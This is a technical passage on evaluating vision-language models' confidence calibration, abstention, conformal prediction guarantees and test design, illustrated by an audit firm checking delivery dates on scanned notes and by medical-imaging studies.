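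The damaged images were also a weak test. Even severe damage lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained models by less than three points, so many of the questions probably didn't depend much on fine visual detail. The method trains models to report lower confidence on damaged images whether or not the damage affects the answer. For example, blur in the margin of a delivery note shouldn't lower confidence in a stamp that is still sharp.

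More recently, *SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) penalises calibration errors during training, then has the model look at the image again while answering only if its confidence is low. This could save a good deal of computation, but it won't catch misreadings made with high confidence.

### Does the confidence depend on the reasoning?

A calibrated model might still attend little to its own work when it states a confidence. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) tested this in three ways on Qwen3-VL, before and after VL-Calibration.

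They first replaced one part of the model's response and left the rest unchanged. For each version, they recorded the probability the model gave to every confidence score from 0 to 10. They then compared these distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, and counted values up to 0.1 as almost no change. The table shows how often confidence barely changed in the 4B model on four maths benchmarks.

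| Part replaced | Before VL-Calibration | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Final answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The figures for the visual description are less worrying than they look, because the replacements were alternative descriptions that another model had written to fit the image. If both descriptions are accurate, confidence should stay the same. The rise after training may also partly result from how the change was calculated. The trained model gives separate visual and reasoning scores, and the reported change is the average of the changes in both. If a new description changed the visual score by 0.18 and left the reasoning score alone, the average would be 0.09, which counts as almost no change. In the 8B model the rise was much smaller, from 64–73% to 70–79%. The results for the final answer are harder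 to explain away, because those replacements were other candidate answers.

The next test hid some or all of the model's reasoning when it was about to state its confidence, but left the answer visible. Confidence fell slightly as the researchers hid more of the reasoning, up to 75%, then rose when they hid all of it. In the trained models it ended slightly above its normal level on average, while in the untrained models it stayed below. This may be because reasoning with random gaps looks like bad reasoning, whereas an answer with no visible reasoning just looks like a short answer. Still, a model that relied heavily on its reasoning should have become much less confident without it.

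Yang and colleagues also looked for phrases that expressed doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5% of the untrained 4B model's responses and 57.2% of the trained model's. They measured confidence just before each phrase and again after the sentence that followed. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the untrained model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it did not fall systematically in either. Some of these phrases introduce a successful correction, after which confidence should rise. But in one example the untrained model corrected itself repeatedly, gave a wrong answer and still stated a confidence of 9 out of 10.

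### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

To measure this, Yang and colleagues propose the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), where "trajectory" means the description, reasoning and answer together. It has two forms:

TGS-self = average of (confidence with the model's own reasoning visible − confidence with it hidden)

TGS-pair = average of (confidence given a sound version − confidence given a flawed version)

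Both range from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means that the text makes little difference. For TGS-pair, the researchers built about 18,000 pairs for each of three kinds of error: a false visual detail, a faulty reasoning step and a wrong answer. The score is the average over the three. These are the results on ten benchmarks:

| Model | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before VL-Calibration | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
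| 4B, after | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| 8B, before VL-Calibration | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 8B, after | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

A TGS-pair of 0.053 means a planted error lowers confidence by about five percentage points, for example from 80% to 75%. ECE improved greatly in both models, but neither form of TGS did. The 4B model's negative TGS-self and the small fall in its TGS-pair could both be due to chance.

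A low TGS-pair isn't always a fault. The researchers planted errors in the description or the reasoning but left the correct final answer in place, so a model asked how likely its answer is to be right could check that answer against the image and rightly remain confident. This reasoning applies to the untrained models, which state one confidence for the answer. It applies less well to VL-Calibration, whose visual confidence is supposed to be about the description, yet false visual details had the least effect of the three kinds of error. The planted errors could be subtle, though, as another vision-language model picked out the flawed version in only 72% to 76% of a sample of pairs.

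Research on text models is divided about where stated confidence comes from. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) took internal activations from just after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, though the question and answer hadn't changed. They conclude that a model evaluates its answer while writing it and stores the result. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found a circuit that inflates stated confidence largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. Both could be true if the model evaluates its answer and the circuit then raises the confidence it states.

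### When a base rate is enough

One could object that none of this matters for calibration, which only compares stated confidence with how often answers are correct. A model can be calibrated even if its stated confidence reflects only its accuracy on that kind of question and not its reasoning.

That is correct as far as the definition goes, and it is more useful than it may sound, because a model that has learned its success rate for different kinds of material can still rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. VL-Calibration's AUROC of about 0.76 shows that its confidence contains information about which answers are wrong, wherever that information comes from.

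This is often enough for deciding how much to review. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to 8,000 printed delivery notes and 80% to 2,000 handwritten ones, and both figures are accurate. The firm can expect about 80 errors in the printed notes and 400 in the handwritten ones. Checking every handwritten note should find about 400 of the 480 errors, even if the model's stated confidence didn't depend on any particular stamp.

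However, the base rates have to fit the firm's own material. On two broader sets of visual questions, MM-Vet and GQA, VL-Calibration made the 4B model's ECE slightly worse, raising it from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet and from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA. The 8B model's ECE improved on both sets but was still 0.344 on MM-Vet and 0.246 on GQA. A firm that starts receiving notes from a new carrier would need to check a sample before trusting the old percentages.

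A confidence score is less useful for defending a single case. Suppose a regulator asks why the firm accepted December as the delivery month on one handwritten note when the stamp says 3 January. The model's 80% confidence describes its accuracy on handwritten notes in general. If the model also wrote "wait, this could be January", the regulator would want to know whether the 80% reflects that doubt, and these experiments give little reason to think it does.

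Every probability refers to some group of similar cases, and in practice it matters how narrow that group is. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains text models to give one confidence score before reasoning and another after answering. If a model would get a question right in eight attempts out of ten, the training target for the first score is 0.8 on every attempt. The target for the second is 1 on the eight correct attempts and 0 on the other two. On one set of maths questions, this roughly halved ECE compared with the best method that used a single score. A lower ECE doesn't prove that the second score takes the reasoning into account, so that score would also need a test like TGS. Even if it passed, it would give the regulator only the probability that the model had read the stamp correctly, and the firm would still have to produce the scan.

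## Abstention and statistical error guarantees

A firm can use a confidence score to decide which answers to accept automatically and which to send to a person, although the score doesn't justify any individual answer. Passing a case on instead of answering is called abstention. Statistical methods can then limit how often the accepted answers are wrong, provided that new cases resemble the ones the firm used to set its acceptance rule.

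### Answering only some of the questions

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage = accepted answers ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong accepted answers ÷ accepted answers

Take the earlier batch of 8,000 printed delivery notes at 99% confidence and 2,000 handwritten ones at 80%, with both figures accurate.

| Rule | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk |
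|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 480 | 4.8% |
| Accept at 90% confidence or more | 80% | 80 | 1.0% |

The stricter rule sends reviewers 2,000 notes, 1,600 of which the model had already read correctly.

Coverage, the share of cases a system answers, and accuracy on those answers mean little separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calls for reporting coverage alongside any accuracy figure for accepted answers, because a system could score perfectly by answering only a few easy cases. The error rate also depends on the denominator. If a system answers for 100 of 10,000 notes and gets 50 wrong, its error rate is 0.5% across all notes but 50% among those it answered. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue for using the rate among accepted answers, since anyone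 can see whether a system has answered.

A system can get the month right even when it has misread the date, so the firm must also decide which errors its limit covers. *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (2026), which checked food labels against a draft regulation, found that a product could get the right result even when the system had misread a nutrient value.

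### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a promise about how often the set contains the right answer. In the common "split" version, someone first establishes the correct dates on *n* notes that played no part in training. A program then gives each note a score:

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct date

A high score means that the model considered the correct date unlikely. The program sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as its threshold the score at rank

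k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the permitted miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 notes and α = 0.05, k = 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score.

For a new note, the set contains every date whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.93, a date needs a probability of at least 0.07 to be included. When the model gives 3 January 0.80, 8 January 0.15 and 3 December 0.03, the set is 3 and 8 January. Both dates put the sale in January, so the cut-off test can go ahead although the exact date is uncertain. If the model instead gave 3 January 0.73 and 3 December 0.10, the set would include dates on both sides of the year-end and the note should go to a person.

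The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new note with any of the 199 others would not change their joint distribution. The new note's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 200. The set contains the correct date if that rank is 190 or lower, which has a probability of 190 ÷ 200, or 95%. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated, but a bad model produces large sets.

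Researchers call this 95% coverage too, though it differs from the share of cases answered. "Set coverage" is a clearer name.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets a firm might have drawn, but a firm usually draws one and keeps using it. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) argues that guarantees for a single calibration set are informative only when the set is very large. With 199 notes, the true coverage of the prediction sets would fall between about 92% and 97% for nine in ten such calibration sets.

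### Limiting errors among accepted answers

A firm might decide to accept a date whenever the prediction set contains only that date. The conformal guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among dates accepted this way. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 sets miss the correct date, as α = 0.05 allows, and that 4,000 sets contain a single date. In the worst case, which the theorem doesn't exclude, all 500 misses are among those 4,000, and 12.5% of the accepted dates are wrong.

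To limit selective risk, the firm instead lists some confidence thresholds in advance. For each one, it counts the labelled cases it would have accepted and the errors among them, then works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It uses the lowest threshold that keeps this upper limit within its target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes such a rule for text models, and the approval threshold from Jin and colleagues has the same aim.

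Suppose a threshold accepts 200 labelled notes, four of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, and the upper limit on the true rate is 4.0%, with a 10% chance that this limit is too low. That meets a 5% target if the firm tested only this threshold, but if it tested 17, one could easily pass by luck. The standard correction divides the 10% among all 17, which raises the limit for this threshold to 6.1%, so it fails.

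The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten fields from one blurred invoice tend to be wrong together, so they provide less evidence than ten fields from ten invoices.

### Looking again before abstaining

*Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) showed that such a limit can force a system to abstain on most claims. The paper tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old open model, on claims that an object was present in a photograph. It scored each claim by the difference between the claim's log-probability with the photograph and with a black image. To keep false claims below 5% of those accepted, the system had to abstain on 82% of the 1,440 claims, even with a threshold chosen in hindsight.

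That figure is worse than an audit firm should expect, because about half the claims were deliberately made false. A model that misreads 2% of stamps would meet a 5% limit without abstaining.

Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition gives the system a third option besides accepting a claim or abstaining. If a claim's score is borderline, the model looks at five enlarged crops of the photograph, since a small object may be clear in one of them. The system then keeps the claim's highest score from any view.

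A second look can only raise a score, and it raises the scores of some false claims too. If the firm keeps the threshold it set for single looks, more false claims will pass. The firm can prevent this by treating the whole procedure, including the rule for when to look again, as one scoring method. It then runs every calibration case through that procedure and sets the threshold on the resulting scores. In one illustration, this raised the threshold from 0.16 to 0.49. The model may take several looks and stop when it is confident, as long as the firm fixes the stopping rule without using the calibration cases.

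These are the results on 3,000 claims, one per photograph, over 300 random divisions into calibration and test cases:

| Procedure | Accepted at 5% limit | Accepted at 10% limit | Accepted at 20% limit | Divisions that broke the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 14% | 23% | 28% | None |
| Second look, recalibrated | 6% | 32% | 42% | None |
| Second look, old threshold | 47% | 60% | 80% | All |

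The last row would look best to a reader who checked only how many claims the system accepted. With recalibration, the second look helped at the 10% and 20% limits. It didn't help at 5% because the method searched 119 combinations of threshold and borderline range, which required a strict correction for multiple tests. With an equally strict correction, the single look accepted only 4% of claims.

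Xu, Wu and colleagues also let the model write its own captions and tested one claim from each of 1,563 captions. About 21% of these claims were false. At a 10% limit, the method certified 34% of the claims, compared with 24% for abstention alone. At 5%, neither certified any, and at 20%, the two were about equal (74% and 75%).

Cropping doesn't suit every question. For claims that one object was to the left of another, the black-image score had an AUROC of only 0.57, because both objects were in the photograph whether or not the claim was true. Comparing the photograph with its mirror image, in which a true claim becomes false, raised the AUROC to 0.77. Turning photographs upside down to test "above" and "below" did no better than chance, probably because upside-down photographs are too unlike the model's training images.

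### A set for every step

A cut-off test has several steps, and an early misreading can make the later steps wrong. *Proof-of-Perception* (Fayyazi and Akrami, 2026) attaches a conformal set to each step. A model with 7 to 9 billion parameters plans a series of operations, such as reading text, locating an object, extracting a value from a chart, or combining results. Each type of operation has its own threshold. If the stamp could read 3 or 8 January, the next step receives both dates instead of one guess.

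A controller, trained to balance errors against compute use, chooses whether to accept each set, retry with a sharper crop or a different tool, expand the plan with more operations, or abort without an answer.

On DocVQA, a benchmark of scanned documents, the method got 78.6% of answers exactly right, compared with 75.0% for the best alternative using the same kind of model. The share of answers without support in the accepted evidence fell from 11.9% to 7.1%. Using sets at each step reduced unsupported answers more than using a single set at the end. On TextVQA, 14.8% of answers were unsupported without sets, 11.9% with a set for the final answer only, and 9.3% with sets at each step.

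The guarantee covers each step separately. If three steps each have 90% set coverage, the chance that all three sets contain the correct answer is 0.9³, or 72.9%, if misses are independent. It falls to its minimum of 70% if misses never coincide. Fayyazi and Akrami measured 90% to 91% for the individual steps and 88.6% for final answers. That is much better than independence would suggest, but they acknowledge that they have no guarantee for the final answer.

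A firm that wants 90% coverage overall can divide the permitted 10% of misses among the steps. With three steps, each needs 96.7% set coverage, which usually means larger sets and more referrals. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) proposes taking the worst score from any step in each calibration case and setting a single threshold from those scores. On a three-step text task with a 90% target, calibrating the steps separately achieved 86.5% coverage, dividing the misses achieved 93.4%, and Kotte's method achieved 96.4%. With an 80% target, however, his method reached only 76.6%, which is a reason to test the whole chain rather than rely on the theorem alone.

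Practical shortcuts weaken the guarantee further. *Proof-of-Perception* considers only readings that the model proposes and keeps at most five per piece of text. If the correct date isn't among them, no threshold can put it in the set. Some of the calibration labels also came from other models or rules of thumb, so part of the measured coverage may reflect agreement with another model rather than with the page.

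### What a 90% average can hide

Suppose 80% of a firm's scans are clean and 20% are poor. If set coverage is 95% on clean scans and 70% on poor ones, the overall figure is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90

The firm has kept its 90% promise, with 1,000 misses in 10,000 notes, but 600 of those misses come from the 2,000 poor scans. If one carrier produced all of those scans, its customers' sales would be much more likely to be recorded in the wrong year.

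In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) found much larger coverage gaps in three CLIP-type image classifiers. They calibrated the classifiers on photographs with a 90% coverage target and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 kinds of object. Average set coverage was still about 86%, but coverage was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the kinds and zero for the worst. Nothing they measured on the photographs predicted which kinds would fail. When they raised the target to 99.9%, coverage for CLIP's worst kind rose to only 31%, and the sets contained 453 of the 1,000 labels on average.

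Limits on selective risk have the same weakness. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested small text models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of question groups changed moderately, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for topics and difficulty levels eliminated the violations for two of the three models on one benchmark, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of those two models stopped answering.

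Setting a separate threshold for each group requires choosing the groups beforehand and having enough labelled cases in each. Even when both conditions are met, pooled results can hide a failure. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that one hospital's excess coverage can cancel another's shortfall when results are pooled. An audit firm that combined results from several clients could miss a shortfall at one of them in the same way.

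### New scanners, forms and model versions

Exchangeability fails when new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. A new scanner may produce fainter digits, and a new form may put the date of printing where the delivery date used to be. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case in which set coverage for kidney disease predictions fell to between 22% and 25% on another hospital's patients, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, so their output looked decisive but was wrong about three quarters of the time.

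The guarantee can also fail when the documents stay the same but the model's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (October 2026) varied two settings on eight small text models. These were the numerical precision of the weights, which operators often reduce to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its likeliest answer. With a 90% target on a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, set coverage was 90% when the settings matched those used in calibration. When they didn't, coverage averaged 64% and fell to 51% for the worst mismatch. The effect was much smaller on some other benchmarks, and they found no simple rule for predicting it.

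Low temperatures caused the most problems. They shift probability to the model's top-ranked answer, so when that answer is wrong, the right answer is more likely to fall outside the set. A customer of a hosted model may not know that the vendor has changed such a setting.

Several repairs exist, but each needs information that a firm may not have:

| Repair | What it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
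| Give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones | A good estimate of how the mix of documents changed | Doesn't correct for a changed model |
| Set a threshold for each scanner or form | Labelled cases from each | Can't cover a form nobody has seen |
| Calibrate under every likely model setting and use the largest threshold | Labelled cases run under each setting | Larger sets, and no protection for untested settings |
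| Adjust the threshold after each hit or miss | A steady supply of correct answers during use | Restores the average, often with much less informative sets |
| Recalibrate on new cases | New labels after each change | The old guarantee has lapsed in the meantime |

*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain-scan research, recommends weighting, calibration by group and continual adjustment for hospitals with different scanners. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that continual adjustment restored average coverage under severe change but made the sets substantially less informative. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, the largest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases, also with larger sets. When Sharma and Dutta recalibrated with labelled sketches of every kind of object,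 set coverage for the worst kind rose to only 75%.

A firm can also screen out documents unlike those it calibrated on. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) shows that the ordinary guarantee still holds for cases that pass such a screen, if the firm fixes the screen beforehand and calibrates only on cases that pass it. The new cases that pass must still be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Checking a random sample of accepted notes every month would test this, since a sharp fall in set coverage is a warning that something has changed.

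### When the image gradually fades

*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, October 2026) tested whether MedGemma, a small open medical model, would abstain on a bad scan on its own. Hao and Floresca selected images that the model had classified correctly and with little uncertainty, then added noise or blur in stages until the image was black. They ran every stage with and without an option to abstain, and the results below come from the runs with that option.

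The breaking point for each set of images was the first stage at which confident, correct answers were no more common than if the model had always picked the most frequent class. The table shows MedGemma's results at that stage.

| Images | Damage | Still answered | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Noise | 65% | 38% |
| Retina | Blur | 16% | 9% |
| Skin | Noise | 100% | 64% |
| Skin | Blur | 100% | 65% |
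| Radiology, yes/no | Noise | 84% | 17% |
| Radiology, yes/no | Blur | 87% | 20% |

Answering at the breaking point isn't always a fault, because the breaking point describes the whole group and some individual images may still be readable. The blacked-out images are clearer evidence because none of them are readable. MedGemma correctly abstained on all 256 blacked-out retina images but gave the same diagnosis for all 346 blacked-out skin images.

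When Hao and Floresca reversed the order of the answer options, correct abstention on the black retina images fell from 100% to zero. A firm that tests an "unreadable" option in one prompt therefore can't assume it will work in another.

The entropy of the model's answer probabilities, used as a measure of uncertainty, identified only some of the errors. At the breaking point, wrong answers with low entropy made up 1% to 17% of cases. At later stages of blur, 78.5% of the wrong answers on skin images had low entropy, so an entropy threshold would have missed them. These results come from artificially damaged images and only one model, because the other two gave too few confident correct answers to analyse. They are still a good reason to include faded and blurred scans as a separate group in the calibration cases.

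### Correct answers lost to caution

Abstention can also discard correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, November 2026) measured this on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model already trained for multiple-choice questions about images. Some of the test questions were unanswerable because the correct option was missing, the options didn't fit the question, or the image was the wrong one.

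Zhang's method, ReFrain, uses a simple classifier on the model's output scores to estimate whether a question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, ReFrain replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". The threshold depends on how many correct answers the firm is willing to lose on a calibration set. Without ReFrain, the model answered about 4,900 of the answerable test questions correctly.

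| Rule | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No added abstention | 55% | 0 |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed in calibration | 62% | 0 |
| ReFrain, losses of up to 0.5% allowed | 74% | 8 |
| Same classifier at its default threshold | 92% | 298 |
| Training the model to refuse | 87% | 140 |

The three rules that use the classifier differ only in the threshold. Overall accuracy can hide how many correct answers a method loses. Another training method that Zhang tested lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 percentage points, because it fixed 41 wrong answers while losing 62 correct ones.

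The zero-loss rule's guarantee uses the same ranking argument as conformal prediction. Zhang calibrated the rule on 183 groups of related questions. If a new group is exchangeable with them, the chance that the rule loses any of that group's correct answers is at most 1 in 184, or 0.54%. This bound applies to one new group from the same source and does not cover the version of the rule that allows some losses.

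It also limits needless referrals, the opposite error from selective risk, and does not limit how many wrong answers the firm still accepts. For delivery notes, a needless referral might take a reviewer a minute, while a wrong date could leave a sale in the wrong year's accounts. Most audit firms would probably accept far more than eight lost answers to catch more of the wrong ones.

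## Designing a test for one specified use

What a firm does with the dates determines how many correct answers it should give up to catch one more wrong date, so a test plan starts with the use, the cases and the consequences of each kind of error. The firm then writes down the claim it wants to test, draws a private sample of real cases and fixes the pass mark. It does this before running the test because a firm that chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the tool meets. It then runs the test, tries the tool alongside staff, and retests after each change.

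### The use and the claim

Breast screening illustrates why evaluators have to specify the use before designing the test. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of a commercial AI model on 30,724 examinations from Norway's screening programme. The model ranked examinations well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but a hospital can't decide much from that number. The study also tested a specific use, in which the AI reads every examination and sends only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. This could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. A screening programme can weigh the reduction in reading against the missed cancers.

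Suppose the tool reads the delivery date on scanned delivery notes for sales that clients recorded in late December. It reports every delivery after 31 December and refers any note it can't read. The firm expects 10,000 notes, printed and handwritten, from several hundred clients, and guesses that 100 of the sales belong in January.

If the tool reads a January delivery as December, the sale stays in the wrong year and probably nobody looks at it again. If it reports or refers a December delivery, a reviewer spends a minute opening the note. The firm decides that it can tolerate missing one of the 100 misdated sales, and needless checks on 5% of the other 9,900 notes, or about eight hours' work. That gives two claims to test:

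- The tool passes fewer than 1% of January deliveries as December ones.
- It reports or refers fewer than 5% of December deliveries.

Both claims are about notes like those in the sample, and the firm wants 95% confidence in each.

### A private sample of real cases

The firm should draw notes at random from last year's files, including the poor-quality scans, before anyone runs the model on them. A public benchmark is unsuitable because the model may have been trained on its questions. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, kept their 50 test cases private for this reason and turned off data sharing in the chat services they tested. A firm that rents a model needs a similar arrangement with its vendor, if only because the notes belong to clients.

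Staff can also spoil a private sample by rewriting the prompt whenever the tool gets a note wrong. The tool will soon do well on those notes but no better on others. The usual remedy is to develop the tool on one part of the sample and set the rest aside for the test. Choosing a confidence threshold also uses up labelled cases. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) makes this point about medical images, where certifying an error limit for accepted answers requires labels from the place that will use the model.

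A random sample is a poor test of the first claim, though. Only about three of 300 notes will be January deliveries, so a program that always answered "December" would be right 99% of the time. The firm needs a separate set of January deliveries. It can find plenty among sales that clients correctly recorded in January although the invoice was dated late December. The ledger entries in those files show the correct month, so the firm has to hide them or change them to December, as they would be in a real misdated sale.

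### How many cases are enough

Suppose the tool makes no errors on *n* independent cases. The 95% upper limit is the error rate *p* at which a result this clean would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 cases, the limit is just under 1%. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. To lower it to 0.1%, the firm would need 2,995 cases without an error, so claims of "99.9% accuracy" based on a few hundred documents deserve suspicion.

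A pass mark of zero errors also fails many good tools. The table shows three pass marks that each establish an error rate of 1% or less, and the chance that tools of different quality would meet each one.

| Errors allowed | Independent cases needed | Tool with a true error rate of 0.5% passes | Tool with a true error rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
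| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

With 299 cases, a tool whose error rate is a tenth of the limit would fail about one test in four, so a firm that can afford the labels should use the bigger sample. For the second claim, 300 December notes are enough, and the tool passes if it needlessly reports or refers at most eight of them.

### Pages from the same client

These figures assume independent cases. Pages from one client often share a scanner, a carrier and a clerk's handwriting, so the tool tends to get them right or wrong together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

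design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of pages per client and ρ is the correlation between errors on two pages from the same client. With ten pages per client and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. So 300 pages count as about 107 independent pages, and if none of them has an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 2.8% instead of 1%.

The cheapest fix is to sample pages from more clients. Taking two pages from each of 150 clients gives a design effect of 1.2, so the 300 pages are equivalent to 250 independent pages and the limit falls to 1.2%. Taking two pages from each of 180 clients, or 360 pages in total, brings the limit back below 1%.

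The firm can't estimate the correlation between pages from the same client using a test without errors, so it has to take the correlation from earlier trials or assume a cautious value. In the worst case, all ten pages from a client are right or wrong together, so thirty clients count as 30 cases and the limit is 9.5%.

Repeated runs don't enlarge the sample either. Running 300 notes three times gives 900 answers, but the sample is still 300 notes. Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show how often the date changes between runs.

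### Case mix and Radiology's Last Exam

A tool's overall score, like average set coverage, depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models on 10,000 X-ray examinations from 67 American sites. One specialised model, MedVersa, wrote reports without significant errors for 89% of normal examinations and 43% of abnormal ones. At those rates, its overall score would be about 80% at a clinic where 80% of examinations are normal, and about 52% at a hospital where 20% are normal.

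Even the ranking can depend on the mix. Another model, MAIRA-2, scored 92% and 42%, so it would beat MedVersa by two points at the clinic and lose to it by half a point at the hospital. MedVersa's rank also varied by site, from first at several sites to between 17th and 20th at others.

RadLE is an extreme example of a test with a chosen mix of cases. Datta and colleagues picked 50 difficult scans, each with a single unambiguous diagnosis, and asked for one specific diagnosis with no expression of uncertainty. In August 2025, qualified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. The 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 20% to 42%, which is about as narrow as 50 cases allow. The researchers describe the set as deliberately biased towards hard cases, so its results don't estimate how often GPT-5 would misread an ordinary X-ray.

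The scores also went out of date quickly. In November, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported a score of 51% through the web interface and an average of 57% over three runs through the API. Whether Gemini outscored the trainees is less clear than the title suggests. In the original paper, trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, so their overall score can't be 45%, as reported. Weighted by the number of scans, their average is 56%, which is above Gemini's web score and about level with its API score.

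The successor, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and lets the model answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and came close to the radiologists. Many open and medical models answered nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

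This scoring is closer to what a hospital needs because it penalizes confident errors. But the penalty equals the credit for a right answer, which won't suit every use. In the delivery-note test, a missed January sale is far worse than a needless referral, so a firm that borrowed this scoring would choose the wrong tool. The firm should report results separately for printed notes, handwritten notes and poor scans, then weight them by how often it handles each type.

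### When the reference answer is uncertain

A test can't show that a tool is more accurate than the answers it is marked against. If the tool disagrees with the labels on a share *d* of cases and a share *l* of the labels are wrong, then

true error rate ≤ d + l

If 2% of the labels are wrong and the tool matches every label, its true error rate is 2%, because it has repeated all the labellers' mistakes. This could happen if people and the tool both misread the same smudged stamps. Measured against the same labels, a perfect tool would appear to make errors on 2% of notes and would fail a 1% limit.

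Expert labels can be much worse than that on hard cases. In a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital, professionals correctly diagnosed difficult X-rays only about 37% of the time yet remained highly confident, according to an article on the Israeli news site ynet (גואטה, 2026, *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*). An expert's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a second opinion, and a majority of experts may still be wrong.

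Dates are easier because the carrier has its own record of the delivery. Where that record is missing, two people can read the original scan at full size without seeing each other's answer or the tool's. Suppose they disagree on 12 of 300 notes. Dropping those 12 would remove some of the hardest notes and make the tool look more accurate than it is. Giving a range is more honest. If the tool matches the labels on the other 288, its error rate on the sample is between zero and 4%, depending on how many of those 12 it got wrong.

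Some notes have no single right answer, such as a note for goods that arrived in two loads, one before the year-end and one after. These notes belong in a separate group, where the correct response is to refer the note to a person.

A firm that rechecks labels only when they disagree with the tool will correct label errors that lowered the tool's score, but it will miss cases where the tool and the label make the same mistake. These corrections can only improve the score, so the firm should also recheck a random sample of agreements.

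### Running the test

The test should use the same model version, prompt, image size and settings as the real work. The firm should score the date and the month separately, since a wrong date can still give the right month. Alongside the ordinary notes, the firm should run the image-removal test and include notes with altered stamps, each with its own pass mark.

Running every note three times shows how repeatable the tool is. Datta and colleagues did this with RadLE and measured agreement using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. GPT-5 averaged 0.64. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about zero, but this is weak evidence about its repeatability because it got almost every case wrong, so nearly all its marks were the same. A raw figure, such as "the date changed between runs on 7 of 300 notes", is easier to interpret than kappa.

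### Trying it alongside staff

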